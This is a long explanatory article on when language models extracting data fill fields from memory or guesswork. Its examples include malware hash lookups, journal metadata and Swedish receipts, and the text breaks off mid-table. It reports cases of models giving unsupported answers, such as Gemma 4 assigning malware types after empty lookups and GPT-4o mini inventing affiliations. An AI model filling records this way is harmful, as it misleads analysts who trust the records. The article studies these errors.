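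The service returns either a stored record or nothing. An empty result means the service has no record of that exact file, which is common for new malware, so the file may still be malicious. A record may contain a verdict (malicious or not), the date the service first received the file, the names under which people submitted it, and a label from each antivirus company. MalwareBazaar adds its own choice of malware family name, which it calls a "signature". For `all.sh`, the signature is Mirai, a family that takes over routers, cameras and similar devices. MalwareBazaar also warns that a listing does not guarantee that the file is malicious.

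The tools that developers give to AI agents may return less than this. In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) simulated the computer logs of two companies, hid attacks in them and had agents investigate. One of the tools, modelled on VirusTotal and a similar service, takes a hash and returns a verdict, a first-seen date and the number of affected machines, but no malware family. If an agent queried this tool and then wrote "Brinelatch" in a record, its log would contain a real lookup, but the result wouldn't support the name. The agent could also enter the first-seen date as the publication date.

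The benchmark doesn't show how often agents make these mistakes, because it scores IP addresses, domains, web addresses and email addresses but not hashes. Five agent designs built on GPT-5.5 found 82% to 88% of the attackers' scored indicators, but only 61% to 72% of the indicators they listed belonged to the attack. This happened even though the simulation's lookup tools draw on its answer key, which makes them more reliable than any real database.

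Pedraza Pohlenz, Hadi and colleagues (2026), in *LCC-LLM*, describe a lookup that does aim for a family name. They were building a dataset of about 35,000 Windows programs, most of them malicious, and needed a label for each. For the files that came from MalwareBazaar, their software worked through these steps:

1. It sent the file's SHA-256 hash to the database and read the report that came back.
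2. If the report gave no conclusive family, it checked linked reports from sandboxes, which are isolated machines that run a suspicious file and record what it does.
3. If those were inconclusive too, it compared the file's import hash with those of known samples.
4. It passed the resulting names through AVClass, a program that standardises the names different antivirus companies use.
5. It labelled whatever remained "unknown".

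The import hash in the third step is an exception to the rule that similar files have unrelated hashes. It is computed from the list of outside functions that a file uses, so two files that use the same functions in the same order get the same import hash. Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues used it only as a last resort because shared functions don't prove shared behaviour. The import hash also wouldn't help a model that has only Northmoor's text, since it can't be computed from a SHA-256 hash. The model would need the file itself or a database record that lists the import hash.

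A language model helped with a later stage of the labelling. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted 2,226 family names into broader categories of malware, and the researchers checked a random selection by hand. A model's memory is much better suited to this task than to identifying hashes, because a family name may appear in many articles that describe what the malware does, whereas most hashes appear in few places, if any, and usually in a list.

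The files in these lookups also came from the database, so every query had a matching entry. An analyst with a new report lacks that guarantee. On the day Northmoor publishes its report, the databases may have no entry for the loader, or only a generic label. A week later, they may list it as Brinelatch because other companies have read the report. A "no family found" record therefore needs to include the date of the query.

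### One file under several names

Antivirus companies name malware independently, and they often disagree. La Grew examined files that attackers had placed on a honeypot, a decoy computer meant to attract them, in the summer of 2022. Avast labelled 1,273 of 1,792 files, and Microsoft labelled 533. Avast's most common label, which covered 517 files, was "Other:Malware-gen", which doesn't name a family. For four files that Avast labelled as a variant of Mirai, VirusTotal's summary label named Gafgyt, a different family.

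Labels also change. Over six hours, 13 more companies began to flag one of the files as malicious, and VirusTotal's summary label went from `trojan.mirai/linux` to `trojan.linux/mirai`. The two labels mean much the same to a person, but a script that takes the text after the slash as the malware family would have returned "linux" before the change and "mirai" afterward.

One remedy is to take a vote among antivirus scanners. *Benchmark Static API Call Datasets for Malware Family Classification* (2021) describes researchers sending MD5 hashes to VirusTotal in batches of 500, the daily limit for a free account, and collecting results from more than 70 scanners. They used the most frequent family name as the label, although some scanners returned only "undefined". However, the votes aren't all independent. La Grew found that Avast and AVG gave the same results, probably because Avast bought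 AVG in 2016, so a vote counts their shared result twice.

Some disagreements are only differences in naming. One Joe Sandbox report lists "Bashlite, Gafgyt", which are two names for one family. Software like AVClass can merge such synonyms if they are in its list. But Joe Sandbox's *Linux Analysis Report*, which covers a single file, lists Mirai, Gafgyt and Okiru, and such software can't decide whether a file is Mirai or Gafgyt when antivirus companies disagree about the code. A model that looks up a hash correctly may therefore return a name that differs from the reference answer, and somebody who knows the families has to judge whether it is wrong.

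### Copying the hash exactly

A lookup works only if the hash reaches the database intact. In an extraction system, a language model often has to write the hash itself, in a field of the record or in its request to the lookup tool.

Peterson (2025), in *Trust But Verify*, tested this kind of copying for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. He asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o to convert 200 indicators of compromise (MD5 hashes, web addresses and IP addresses) to STIX, a standard format that security teams use to exchange threat data. Every output was valid STIX, but the values inside were often wrong. Gemini did better overall, but both models frequently omitted or altered the hashes. The published summary gives no error counts. Newer models may well copy more accurately, but the test shows that a format check can't detect this problem, because an MD5 hash with one wrong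 character is still 32 valid characters.

Hashes are difficult to copy for the same reason that they are uninformative. If a model drops a letter from "Baltic", the rest of the headline shows what the word should be, and a search engine will probably find the article anyway. But 63 characters of a SHA-256 hash don't help predict the 64th. Small error rates also add up over a long string. If a model miscopied one character in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would copy 0.999⁶⁴, or about 94%, of SHA-256 hashes correctly. The other 6% or so would be useless as lookup keys.

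A search for the wrong hash returns no record, exactly as it would for a new piece of malware. An analyst could then conclude that nobody has seen the loader before, even though the database has a record of it under the correct hash. A model that receives the same empty result may guess an answer.

Software can prevent most of this by searching the text for 64 consecutive hexadecimal characters and passing the match directly to the database. In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente, Croquet Thorne found that rule-based tools extracted indicators more precisely than language models did, while the models were better with loosely written text. He suggested combining the two. If a model has to write the hash, a program can check that the exact string appears in the input. That check would also catch a model that completes an abbreviated hash. If Northmoor's page had really printed only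 `3b7e91c4…a6d20f`, any full hash in the record would contain 50 characters that the page doesn't have.

### A test with empty lookup pages

In August 2026 the SANS Internet Storm Center, whose volunteers monitor internet attacks, published a test in which the lookups failed. In *Using Gemma4 with Ollama*, Bruneau (2026) gave a small version of Google's Gemma 4 model the hashes of files that attackers had downloaded to his honeypot, along with pages from two lookup sites, VirusTotal and CyberGordon. Among other things, he asked it to identify the malware family of the three most common files.

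Both pages were empty shells like those that Zhang found, with no results. The VirusTotal text was a request to enable JavaScript, and the CyberGordon text was general advice about browsers. The model described the VirusTotal text as boilerplate, recommended repeating the lookups, and warned that the lack of a result did not mean a file was safe.

Under the heading for malware families, it nevertheless gave each file a type:

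| File | Type that Gemma 4 gave | Reason that it gave |
|---|---|---|
| `197c7440…` | Botnet/Loader Malware | Very frequent, regular downloads |
| `31d41818…` | Backdoor/Keylogger | Similar to the top file, but perhaps used to steal data |
| `94f2e4d8…` | Credential Stealer/Dropper | Perhaps one stage of a larger attack |

None of these is a family, which is what Bruneau had asked for. The types also go beyond the evidence. The model had evidence that attackers had repeatedly downloaded all three files. That makes "botnet" a sensible guess for any of them, since honeypots mostly attract automated attacks. But it gives no reason to call the second file a keylogger and the third a credential stealer. The model's explanations would have been no less plausible with those two labels swapped.

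The model introduced the list by stating that it had no threat intelligence results for the hashes and was relying on a pattern of "high-volume command-and-control behavior". Anyone who reads the whole answer can learn from this that the types are guesses and that the lookups need repeating, which is far better than claiming that a failed lookup had succeeded. But the disclosure adds no support for the types, and it isn't entirely accurate. Command and control is the traffic attackers use to direct machines they have taken over, while the data recorded file downloads.

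The disclosure is also easy to lose. If a program turned the answer into a record with the fields "hash" and "malware family", the record would contain "Backdoor/Keylogger" but not the disclosure above the list. People can lose it too. A blog post by the company Security Arsenal praised the test for comparing Gemma's output with VirusTotal and CyberGordon, which it called a "validation loop", but Bruneau's article reports no such check. Bruneau concluded that the output was a nice summary, as long as the model has the right sites to gather information from.

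The test can't show whether the guesses were right, because Bruneau didn't publish the files' real labels. The security company OffSeq had listed the first hash a month earlier. Its report, *Malicious SHA-256 file hash 197c74408e15…*, classifies the file as malicious and says the company's honeypots recorded it twice between 28 June and 6 July 2026, but doesn't name a malware family. The test was also a single run of a model small enough for a personal computer, so it gives one example of the behaviour but doesn't measure how common it is.

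*Analysis of a Year of Files Uploaded to DShield Sensors* (Bruneau, 2026) describes two honeypots on which a script attaches VirusTotal's information to each file's hash. Bruneau's database queries then count only the files for which VirusTotal supplied a name, so no model has the opportunity to invent names for the rest.

### Whether models remember hashes

A model without tools could still give the right family if its training data included a page that printed the hash next to the family's name. Many security reports end with a list of hashes. G DATA's *When LLMs erode trust* (2026) asks researchers to publish the hash of every file they examined, unless the law or confidentiality prevents it, so that others can verify their findings. Each report that does this also adds to the text from which a future model might learn which family a hash belongs to.

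No systematic test of whether models remember such pairs appears to exist. The closest is one question in *IoC detection experiments with ChatGPT*, published on Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky. The researchers gave an early version of ChatGPT a well-known MD5 hash of WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, and it failed to identify the file. One hash tested on a long-obsolete model isn't enough to settle the question. The same hash would be a poor choice for a new test because the article prints it beside the name WannaCry, so a current model that answered correctly might have learned the pair from the article.

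ChatGPT did better in the same experiments when the input contained words it could interpret. It correctly called a set of domains belonging to the criminal group FIN7 malicious, saying that the names seemed designed to look legitimate. It inferred this purpose from the words, much as a model infers a headline from a slug, without recognising the domains as FIN7's. It also picked out the two malicious programs running on a test computer, with no false alarms, from their names and the commands that had started them. Securelist found it hard to explain why the model handled the traces on the computer better than hashes and domains, and wondered whether OpenAI had filtered the training data. A simpler explanation for hashes is that the string contains nothing to interpret, so the model can recognise a hash only if it has memorised the whole string.

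A proper test would turn off the model's tools and ask about hashes that appeared on many pages before its training ended, on one page, and on none. It would also include random 64-character strings. If the model answered "Mirai" to a random string, its correct answers about real Mirai files would be weak evidence of memory, because Mirai is common enough to be a good guess. Testers would also need to check what the pages contained. OffSeq's page, for example, lists the file as malicious but doesn't name its family, so a model that had memorised the page perfectly still couldn't get the family from it.

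A model is unlikely to have identified the family in Northmoor's record by recalling the hash. If Northmoor was the first to publish the hash, and its page never names the family, a model could have learned to link the two only from later pages that printed both. A model that returns "Brinelatch" from memory more likely recognised the story of fake invoices at Baltic ports, which news coverage would have described.

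## When does a model fill a field from its training data?

A model can recall "Brinelatch" from news coverage only if its training data contained enough of that coverage for it to learn the name, and it must then answer from memory instead of leaving the field empty. Most research on these two conditions uses plain questions, and only a few studies look at what a model recalls while it processes a document.

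### How often the model met the fact

Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly with every piece of text, so a fact that appears in thousands of documents affects them much more than one that appears in a single report. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Predictable Confabulations* using academic references, whose fields a program can check separately. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million papers, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A verification service then compared each title, author list, year, journal and identifier with scholarly databases. Smith co-founded the service, but human reviewers agreed with it on 94% of a sample, and it never passed a reference that they judged fake.

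For 16 models from four families, the scores roughly followed this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ is a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model with 405 billion parameters should score about 0.81 on climate change and 0.35 on rural school dropout. A model with 8 billion should score about 0.26 even on climate change. The two coefficients imply that making a model ten times larger raises the score about as much as choosing a topic with 1,600 times as many papers.

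The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. The number of papers on a topic only approximates how often any one of them appeared in a model's training data. *LMEnt* (2025), which counted mentions of people and things in the training data itself, found that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns and forgets. When a fact first appears in training may also matter. Still, Smith and colleagues found the same pattern within topics. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model could recall less famous work.

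The prompt asked for ten references and no commentary, and only one of the 912 combinations of model and topic ended in a refusal. When a model couldn't recall enough references, it rarely left the list short. The smallest Llama model gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models often named a real paper but got one of its bibliographic fields wrong.

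A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving the model the article's text up to the word before the answer and having it either continue the sentence or answer a question. They tested recall by asking four questions without the text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they had to answer without reasoning first. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between facts from popular and unpopular pages was 5 percentage points in storage and 21 in recall.

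Part of the difference comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four questions. Even so, the storage test closely resembles extraction from an incomplete document, because the model receives a passage from a real source and has to supply a name or date that the passage lacks. A model given a document may therefore produce facts that it could not produce if asked a question without the document. Nobody has tested this with extraction prompts. Calderon and colleagues also used the original text, whereas Northmoor's report would only resemble the news coverage.

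They also found that models did worse on questions that reversed the order of the source, such as asking which band played at a club when the article names the band before the club. Asking for a malware family given a description of the attack often reverses the order in the same way. But the disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice tests, so a form that lists the permitted family names may make recall easier than an open field. When models built for reasoning could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't produce directly. A developer who turns reasoning on to improve accuracy may therefore also get more values that the model recalled from its training data.

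### What a familiar name sets off

A model may give an answer even when it has none stored, and research on the inside of models suggests why. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a search inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers found that this model declines to answer by default, because a group of features that is active for any question pushes it to reply that it has too little information. A well-known name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features, which suppress the default and let the model answer. The model had not learned about anyone named Michael Batkin, so that name leaves the default in place. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin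 plays chess.

This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The same could happen in extraction. If a report mentions Emotet in passing, a model whose training data contains the name thousands of times may be more likely to fill in a date or an alias for it, whether or not it has learned them.

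*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had found similar features in a different model, Gemma 2. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player, and strengthening the "known" signal made it invent an answer. The two results support each other, but Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on prompts of a few dozen words.

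Later work suggests that a model's readiness to answer is largely separate from what it has learned. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, altered the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, just before it produced its first word. Pushing the state away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the correct answers unchanged. Refusals can also be a poor guide to what a model doesn't know. The model refused 147 of Kazei's 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of these questions named a recent year. It refused none of the questions about obscure older facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, and got two-thirds of them wrong.

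A model won't necessarily refuse to answer when its internal activity signals a problem, either. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction in a model's internal activity that separated invented names, such as the country "Norlandia", from real ones without error. The same direction pushed the output away from words like "fictional" and towards the openings of made-up answers.

In the experiment closest to extraction, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (*The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, 2026) tested ten open models on unanswerable questions, including reading-comprehension questions whose passage didn't contain the answer. Before the model wrote anything, they took its score for the likeliest first word of an answer and subtracted its score for the likeliest first word of a reply such as "I don't know". A positive difference indicated that the model would answer, and the sign of the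 difference correctly predicted what the model did about 98% of the time. On average, the difference was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models. Components in the network's early layers raised the difference, and components in later layers lowered it, often by too little to change the outcome.

Nguyen and colleagues did not sort the resulting answers into recalled and invented ones. In all of these experiments, the model could decline by writing a sentence, but a model filling in a record can decline only by leaving the field empty. OpenAI's test with missing charts suggests that a strict format can make a model more likely to answer, but nobody has yet traced these internal signals while a model fills in a form.

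### Journal articles without their journals

The largest direct test of whether models recall missing fields comes from research evaluation. In some countries, experts grade published research, and language models can imitate their grades fairly well from a title and abstract. Mike Thelwall wanted to know whether a model might be remembering an article's reputation instead of assessing its text. In *Do large language models know basic facts about journal articles?* (2026), he gave GPT-4o mini, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked for the journal, year of publication, first author's affiliation and number of citations. Titles and abstracts seldom state any of these. He also gave the most cited and the uncited articles to six other models, including GPT-4.1.

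| Model | Articles | Journal | Affiliation | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 951 uncited | 2.7% | 6.7% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 979 highly cited | 32.6% | 13.6% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 951 uncited | 6.4% | 8.0% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 979 highly cited | 56.8% | 18.5% | 57.0% |

The journal column fits the frequency rule best. Every paper that cites an article repeats the journal's name in its reference list, so the title and journal appear together in the training data hundreds of times if the article is highly cited and perhaps once if it isn't. Reference lists don't give affiliations, and high citation counts raised the affiliation score much less. The highly cited articles had a median of 784 citations, yet GPT-4o mini named the wrong journal for two-thirds of them. Both GPT models are old, and larger ones would probably do better.

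The year column is weaker evidence of recall than it looks. Every article in the study came from 2021, so a model that picked at random from five recent years would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on uncited articles, 29.8%, is not far above that. A model can also infer the year from an article's subject. An abstract about the first COVID-19 vaccines, for instance, probably dates from around 2021.

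Thelwall checked whether the model was guessing affiliations just by naming prestigious universities that produce many famous papers. When he shuffled its guesses at random among the highly cited articles, the share of matches fell from 13.6% to 1.2%, so the guesses depended on the specific article. But, as Thelwall acknowledges, the model may have named an institution known for the article's topic without remembering the article itself. The scoring was also generous, since a guess counted as correct if it matched any author's affiliation.

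When the input gave GPT-4o mini no basis for an answer, it often wrote a placeholder. "University of XYZ" was its most common answer in five of the ten sets of articles, and it gave that answer 2,727 times for the journal *IEEE Access*. A placeholder is easy to spot, but a reader would have no reason to doubt a record that names a real university. For the physics journal *Physical Review B*, the model's most common answer was the University of California, Berkeley, which it gave 1,845 times and which matched the first author's affiliation 26 times.

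These scores come from a prompt that asked the model to guess. Thelwall first asked it to "report" the four facts, and in a pilot with 25 articles it often left fields blank, sometimes with a note that the title and abstract didn't contain the information. When he changed "report" to "guess", the model drew on more than the text and filled in the form. He gives no counts for the pilot, so the size of the effect is unknown. An instruction such as "complete every field" could plausibly have the same effect in a commercial system, even if its designers didn't intend to invite guesses.

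### Recall or a good guess at the subject

*Physical Review B* is an outlier in Thelwall's results. GPT-4o mini named the right journal for 41.7% of the 5,048 *Physical Review B* articles, a higher share than for the most cited articles of the year, although the median article in the journal had only nine citations. (The paper's abstract can be read as giving 41.7% as the score for the year of publication, but that score was 20.1%.) The model named the right journal for 0.3% of articles in *Energies*, which also had a median of nine citations.

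The model wrongly answered *Physical Review Letters*, a sister journal that covers all of physics, for 2,505 of the articles. Those answers and the correct ones make up about 91% of the set. The model seems to have recognised the subject as the physics of solid materials, for which these two journals are obvious choices, and picked one of them. If it had recognised individual articles, it should not have named the wrong journal for half of them. It should also have done better on the other questions, but its scores for affiliation (1.8%) and year were among the lowest in the study.

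The same process had the opposite result for *Energies*. Many journals publish research on energy, and the model named *Renewable Energy* most often, so it identified *Energies* correctly only 26 times. A high score may therefore mean only that a subject has one or two dominant journals. A direct test would be to give the model articles from other journals on the same physics as those in *Physical Review B*. If it assigned them to *Physical Review B* just as often, it would be inferring the journal from the subject.

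The same doubt applies to the main result, the 32.6% score for highly cited articles. Some of that score may come from abstracts that read like the kind of work *Nature* publishes, since *Nature* was the model's most common answer for that set and Thelwall reports the shuffled comparison only for affiliations. But *Nature* accounted for only 104 of the 979 answers, so naming it by default can't explain most of the score.

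The difference matters to someone who keeps a database because a model that infers the journal from an article's subject will predictably assign unusual articles to the journals that most often cover that subject. Checking a sample of typical articles won't reveal these errors.

### Correct relationships with the wrong evidence

Thelwall's model could not have found the journal in its input. In ordinary extraction, the document contains some values but not others, so it is harder to tell which ones the model recalled. *Ghost Entities*, a 2026 benchmark from Scidonia, a company that works on extracting knowledge from documents, seems to show recall on a large scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro extracted entities, events and relationships from eight documents, and had to cite a phrase from the document as evidence for each item. The benchmark counted an item as unsupported if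 the cited phrase gave it no support.

By that measure, 11.5% of GPT-5.4's relationships were unsupported, compared with 1.0% of Claude's and 0.5% of Gemini's. On Wikipedia's article about large language models, 169 of GPT-5.4's 231 relationships (73.2%) were unsupported. The article cites many papers, and the model had turned the citations into statements of authorship, for example that Tom B. Brown wrote "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners". The phrase the model cited as support contained only the paper's title. Brown is the paper's first author, and Scidonia concluded that the model had supplied correct facts from its training data.

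The conclusion is plausible for such famous papers, but the benchmark doesn't establish it. A cited phrase that lacks the author's name shows only that the model cited the wrong phrase, or too short a one. The name may be elsewhere in the document, and here it very likely was, because Wikipedia's reference lists normally print the authors beside the title. If the text that GPT-5.4 received included those lists, the model could have read "Brown, Tom B." a few words away from the phrase it cited. Scidonia reports similar cases for Claude, whose unsupported entities from the same article included *South Park* and Hinglish even though the article mentions both.

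The claim that most of the flagged items are true also rests on few checks. Scidonia gives verdicts on six of GPT-5.4's relationships, rating four true, one partly true and one unverified. That is a small sample for 169 items, especially since Scidonia does not explain how the six were chosen.

The gap between Claude's 1.0% and GPT-5.4's 11.5% may be partly an effect of the scoring, if the benchmark used the same scorer as Scidonia's earlier one, *Which LLM Finds People Best?* That benchmark, which tested the extraction of people's names, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score the results and had no reference answers from human annotators. Scidonia warned in it that Claude may be more generous to its own extractions.

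Scidonia's remedy is a second pass, in which a model receives each item with its cited phrase and judges whether the phrase supports it. With the unsupported items removed, GPT-5.4's rate for relationships fell to 0.2%. The second pass applies nearly the same test as the benchmark's scoring, so removing the items that fail it should bring the score close to zero. The result does show that a model can reliably spot these mismatches when that is its only task, even though the same kind of model produced them.

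The 0.2% doesn't account for items that the check wrongly deletes. The check would delete *South Park*, which the article mentions, along with anything the model had recalled from its training data, and the benchmark doesn't report how many items like *South Park* the second pass removed. A more lenient check would search the whole document for better evidence before deleting an item. That check would keep Brown's authorship if the reference list contains it and remove the claim if it came only from the model's training data.

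### Wrong numbers on Swedish receipts

Scidonia looked at unsupported values that were mostly true. Pelgrom and Grahn (2025), in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, looked only at false ones. They had two models, GPT-4o and the open model ARIA, read 3,000 photographs and scans of Swedish receipts and compared five fields with an answer key. They then sorted the mistakes by hand into three groups:

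| Group | GPT-4o | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| The model returned the wrong item, or nothing | 138 | 4,124 |
| The model found the right item but miscopied it | 403 | 605 |
| The value seemed to come from training data | 103 | 129 |
| All mistakes | 644 | 4,858 |

The last group covers words and numbers that were clearly not misreadings of anything on the receipt. Of GPT-4o's 103, 94 were organisation numbers, the ten-digit identifiers of Swedish companies and other bodies, and 110 of ARIA's 129 were dates. Both models had the same prompt, which allowed an empty answer for both fields, but they dealt with uncertainty very differently. Blanks made up 98% of ARIA's mistakes on organisation numbers and 9% of GPT-4o's.

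Pelgrom and Grahn attribute this third group to "skewed training data", but they inferred the cause from how the values looked and did not test it. A wrong organisation number could be another company's real number, which the model had learned, or ten digits in the right format that belong to nobody. Looking up the 94 numbers in the Swedish company register would have helped distinguish these two cases.

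Most of these values were also similar to the correct ones. 85 of GPT-4o's 103 scored above 60% on a measure of shared characters in the same order. The model might have read part of a value and filled in the rest. But the similarity might be weak evidence of this, since the numbers of Swedish limited companies usually begin with 55, and any two recent dates share several digits.

The study could not have identified correct values that GPT-4o recalled from training. Pelgrom and Grahn removed every answer that matched the key, so if GPT-4o had recalled a supermarket chain's organisation number where a crease hid the digits, the answer would have counted as a correct reading. They also removed every case in which the key had no entry. These would include receipts that didn't show the field, where a model would most need recalled information to fill it. The 103 mistakes, under 1% of the 15,000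 fields compared, are therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-4o filled a gap from training.

### The harm in a true value

A false organisation number causes trouble as soon as somebody tries to use it. A correct value recalled from training data causes no such trouble, and Scidonia argues that this makes it more dangerous than a false one, because a reviewer who checks facts will approve it. Whether it does any harm depends on what people use the record for. An analyst who wants to know which malware hit the ports loses nothing if the model recalled "Brinelatch" correctly, but somebody who treats the record as an account of what Northmoor published will be misled.

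Values that a model recalls from its training data can be out of date. The data ends at a certain date, and even for earlier facts the model tends to recall whatever most documents repeated, which may be outdated. If researchers decided last month that Brinelatch is really two families, the model will go on supplying the old name. People make the same mistake. Thelwall's paper, for example, gives Lagos as the correct answer to "Capital of Nigeria?", although Abuja replaced it in 1991. Recalled values can also be too new. A model that processes a 2015 article about Twitter may record the company as X, which is its correct name now but not the name in the article.

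A model can also replace the document's own wording with a value it recalls from training. Suppose Northmoor had called the loader "Cluster 9" because its analysts doubted that it belonged to Brinelatch. A model that replaced this label with the better-known one would attribute to Northmoor a conclusion that the company had deliberately avoided. In a contract or a medical record, the writer may have chosen a term carefully, and a better-known equivalent can change the meaning. Substitution also hides errors in the document. If the document credits a paper to the wrong author and the model writes the right one, an editor using the extracted records to find mistakes will miss that one.

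The damage is hardest to see when recalled values seem to confirm one another. Suppose ten companies publish reports on the port attacks, and only one names Brinelatch. A model learns the name from news coverage of that report, and an analyst later uses the model to extract the malware family from all ten. The model fills in Brinelatch each time, so the database shows ten companies in agreement, although nine never named a family. Analysts commonly trust an attribution more when independent sources share it, so the nine recalled values would raise their confidence without adding any evidence. If the one company withdrew its attribution, correcting its record would leave the other nine unchanged, and the name would still appear to have the support of nine companies.

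## When does reading between the lines of a document become guessing?

Northmoor's text doesn't contain the word "phishing", but it describes staff receiving emails with a fake invoice attached, which is phishing. A model that enters "phishing" as the attack method has inferred it from the document. A model might also record that the attackers broke into two port operators, but that would be a guess, because nothing in the text shows that anybody opened the invoice.

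Extracting data from threat reports takes a lot of inference. Analysts want to know what the attackers used each address for, but reports often list addresses without explaining them. Analysts also label attackers' methods with codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, but many reports describe the techniques without giving the codes. *TTPRINT* (Cheng, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of malware that "writes itself to the Run registry key to survive reboots". This is T1547, "Boot or Logon Autostart Execution", although the description and the official name have almost no words in common. A rule that accepted only values printed in the text would reject T1547, even though a specialist would consider it obvious.

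### Grading the evidence

SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph* describes how the security company tried to set a limit on inference. Its system processes a threat report in three phases:

1. A cleaning program removes menus, sidebars, scripts, and page headers and footers, and converts the rest to plain text.
2. Three extractors, each using a language model, read the text. One collects domains and IP addresses, another collects file hashes, and the third lists the attackers' actions in order, with their ATT&CK codes.
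3. The model links each address or hash to the actions that used or produced it, so that the separate records form one connected graph.

The first two extractors also fill in 12 fields about the indicators' context. Some hold text copied from the report, such as a file path, and others take a label from a fixed list. For example, `usage` distinguishes addresses that attackers used to control infected machines from those that only hosted files, and `is_compromised` distinguishes hijacked legitimate sites from ones that attackers set up. The model can also answer "None" if the evidence is insufficient.

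The prompt defines three grades of evidence. High means an explicit statement, medium means a strong implication that several consistent observations support, and low means a weak or speculative cue. The model must ignore low-grade evidence. Applied to Northmoor's text, the grades would probably look like this:

| Possible value | Evidence in the text | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The loader arrived by email attachment | The emails had a fake invoice attached | High |
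| The emails to both operators belonged to one campaign | They used the same trick and the same loader | Medium |
| The attackers got into both operators' computers | Staff received the emails | Low |
| The attackers wanted money | The attachment looked like an invoice | Low |

For a field with a fixed list, the model first collects every label that has high or medium evidence. If there are none, it enters None, and if there is one, it enters that label. If there are several, it uses a combined label such as "both" where the field has one and the evidence supports it, and otherwise follows a rule written for that field. The prompt also includes the rule that "absence of evidence for one label is not evidence for another". So the model can't conclude that the attackers registered a domain themselves just because the report doesn't describe it as hijacked.

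These rules still leave the model to decide between medium and low. SentinelOne also found that the names of fields and labels measurably affected accuracy. A field called "victims" may well lead a model to enter "two port operators" when it would have given a more cautious answer for a field called "organisations breached".

### When two answers are defensible

SentinelOne tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, against human-prepared reference answers covering 343 indicators and 1,859 labelled values in the context fields. It describes the results as preliminary and doesn't use them to rank the models. The clearest gain was in speed, as analysts took an average of 41 minutes per report and the extractors took about 3.3.

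The people who prepared the reference answers also had to decide how much to infer. For example, a report might list an IP address in a table without explanation, while the rest of the report mostly discusses servers that control infected machines. One analyst might label the address as a control server, while a stricter one would enter None. SentinelOne considers both reasonable, so its reference answers accept more than one value in ambiguous cases.

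In these cases, the models also sometimes switched between accepted values when they processed the same report again, even with temperature set to zero where a model allowed it. An analyst who runs the extraction once won't see that another run might produce a different value. Asking a second model may not help much, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to make the same mistakes on `usage`. Their agreement on that field is therefore weak evidence that the report supports the value.

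ATT&CK codes cause similar disagreements. *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentence "The adversary acquired administrative credentials from the server." One expert might choose T1003, which covers copying credentials from a computer's memory, and another T1552, which covers finding them somewhere insecure. The sentence doesn't show which method the adversary used. It supports only "Credential Access", the broader ATT&CK category that contains both techniques, much as Northmoor's address supports a month but not a day. If a form accepts only technique codes, the model must either guess or leave the field blank.

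Meng and colleagues cite two measurements of disagreement over technique labels. When two annotators listed the techniques in the same documents, their lists matched with an F1 score of only 54%, where identical lists would score 100%. When three major security vendors' products detected the same malicious items, they had no technique label in common for 51% of them. A model's score therefore depends partly on whose labels it has to match. One system scored 92% on its creators' own data, but its accuracy was 22.5% on an independent dataset. Differences in writing style could explain some of that drop, but different labelling habits probably contributed too.

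### Two ways to get a blank wrong

A model can leave a field empty when the document supports a value, or supply a value when it should have left the field empty. SentinelOne measures both errors. To calculate them, count the fields in three groups:

- *a*: the model enters None, and so does the reference answer.
- *b*: the model enters None, but the reference answer has a value.
- *c*: the model enters a value, but the reference answer is None.

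The two rates are then:

false discovery rate = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

false negative rate = *c* / (*a* + *c*)

The names "false discovery rate" and "false negative rate" are confusing here because None, meaning a blank field, counts as the positive result. The false discovery rate is the share of the model's blanks that should have been filled in, so a high rate means the model is too cautious. The false negative rate is how often the model fills in a field when it should leave it blank, so a high rate means the model speculates.

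Suppose a model fills in 100 fields under two policies. The reference answers give a value for 70 fields and None for 30.

| | Permissive policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct None (*a*) | 18 | 29 |
| Unwarranted None (*b*) | 2 | 16 |
| Value where None was due (*c*) | 12 | 1 |
| False discovery rate | 2/20 = 10% | 16/45 = 36% |
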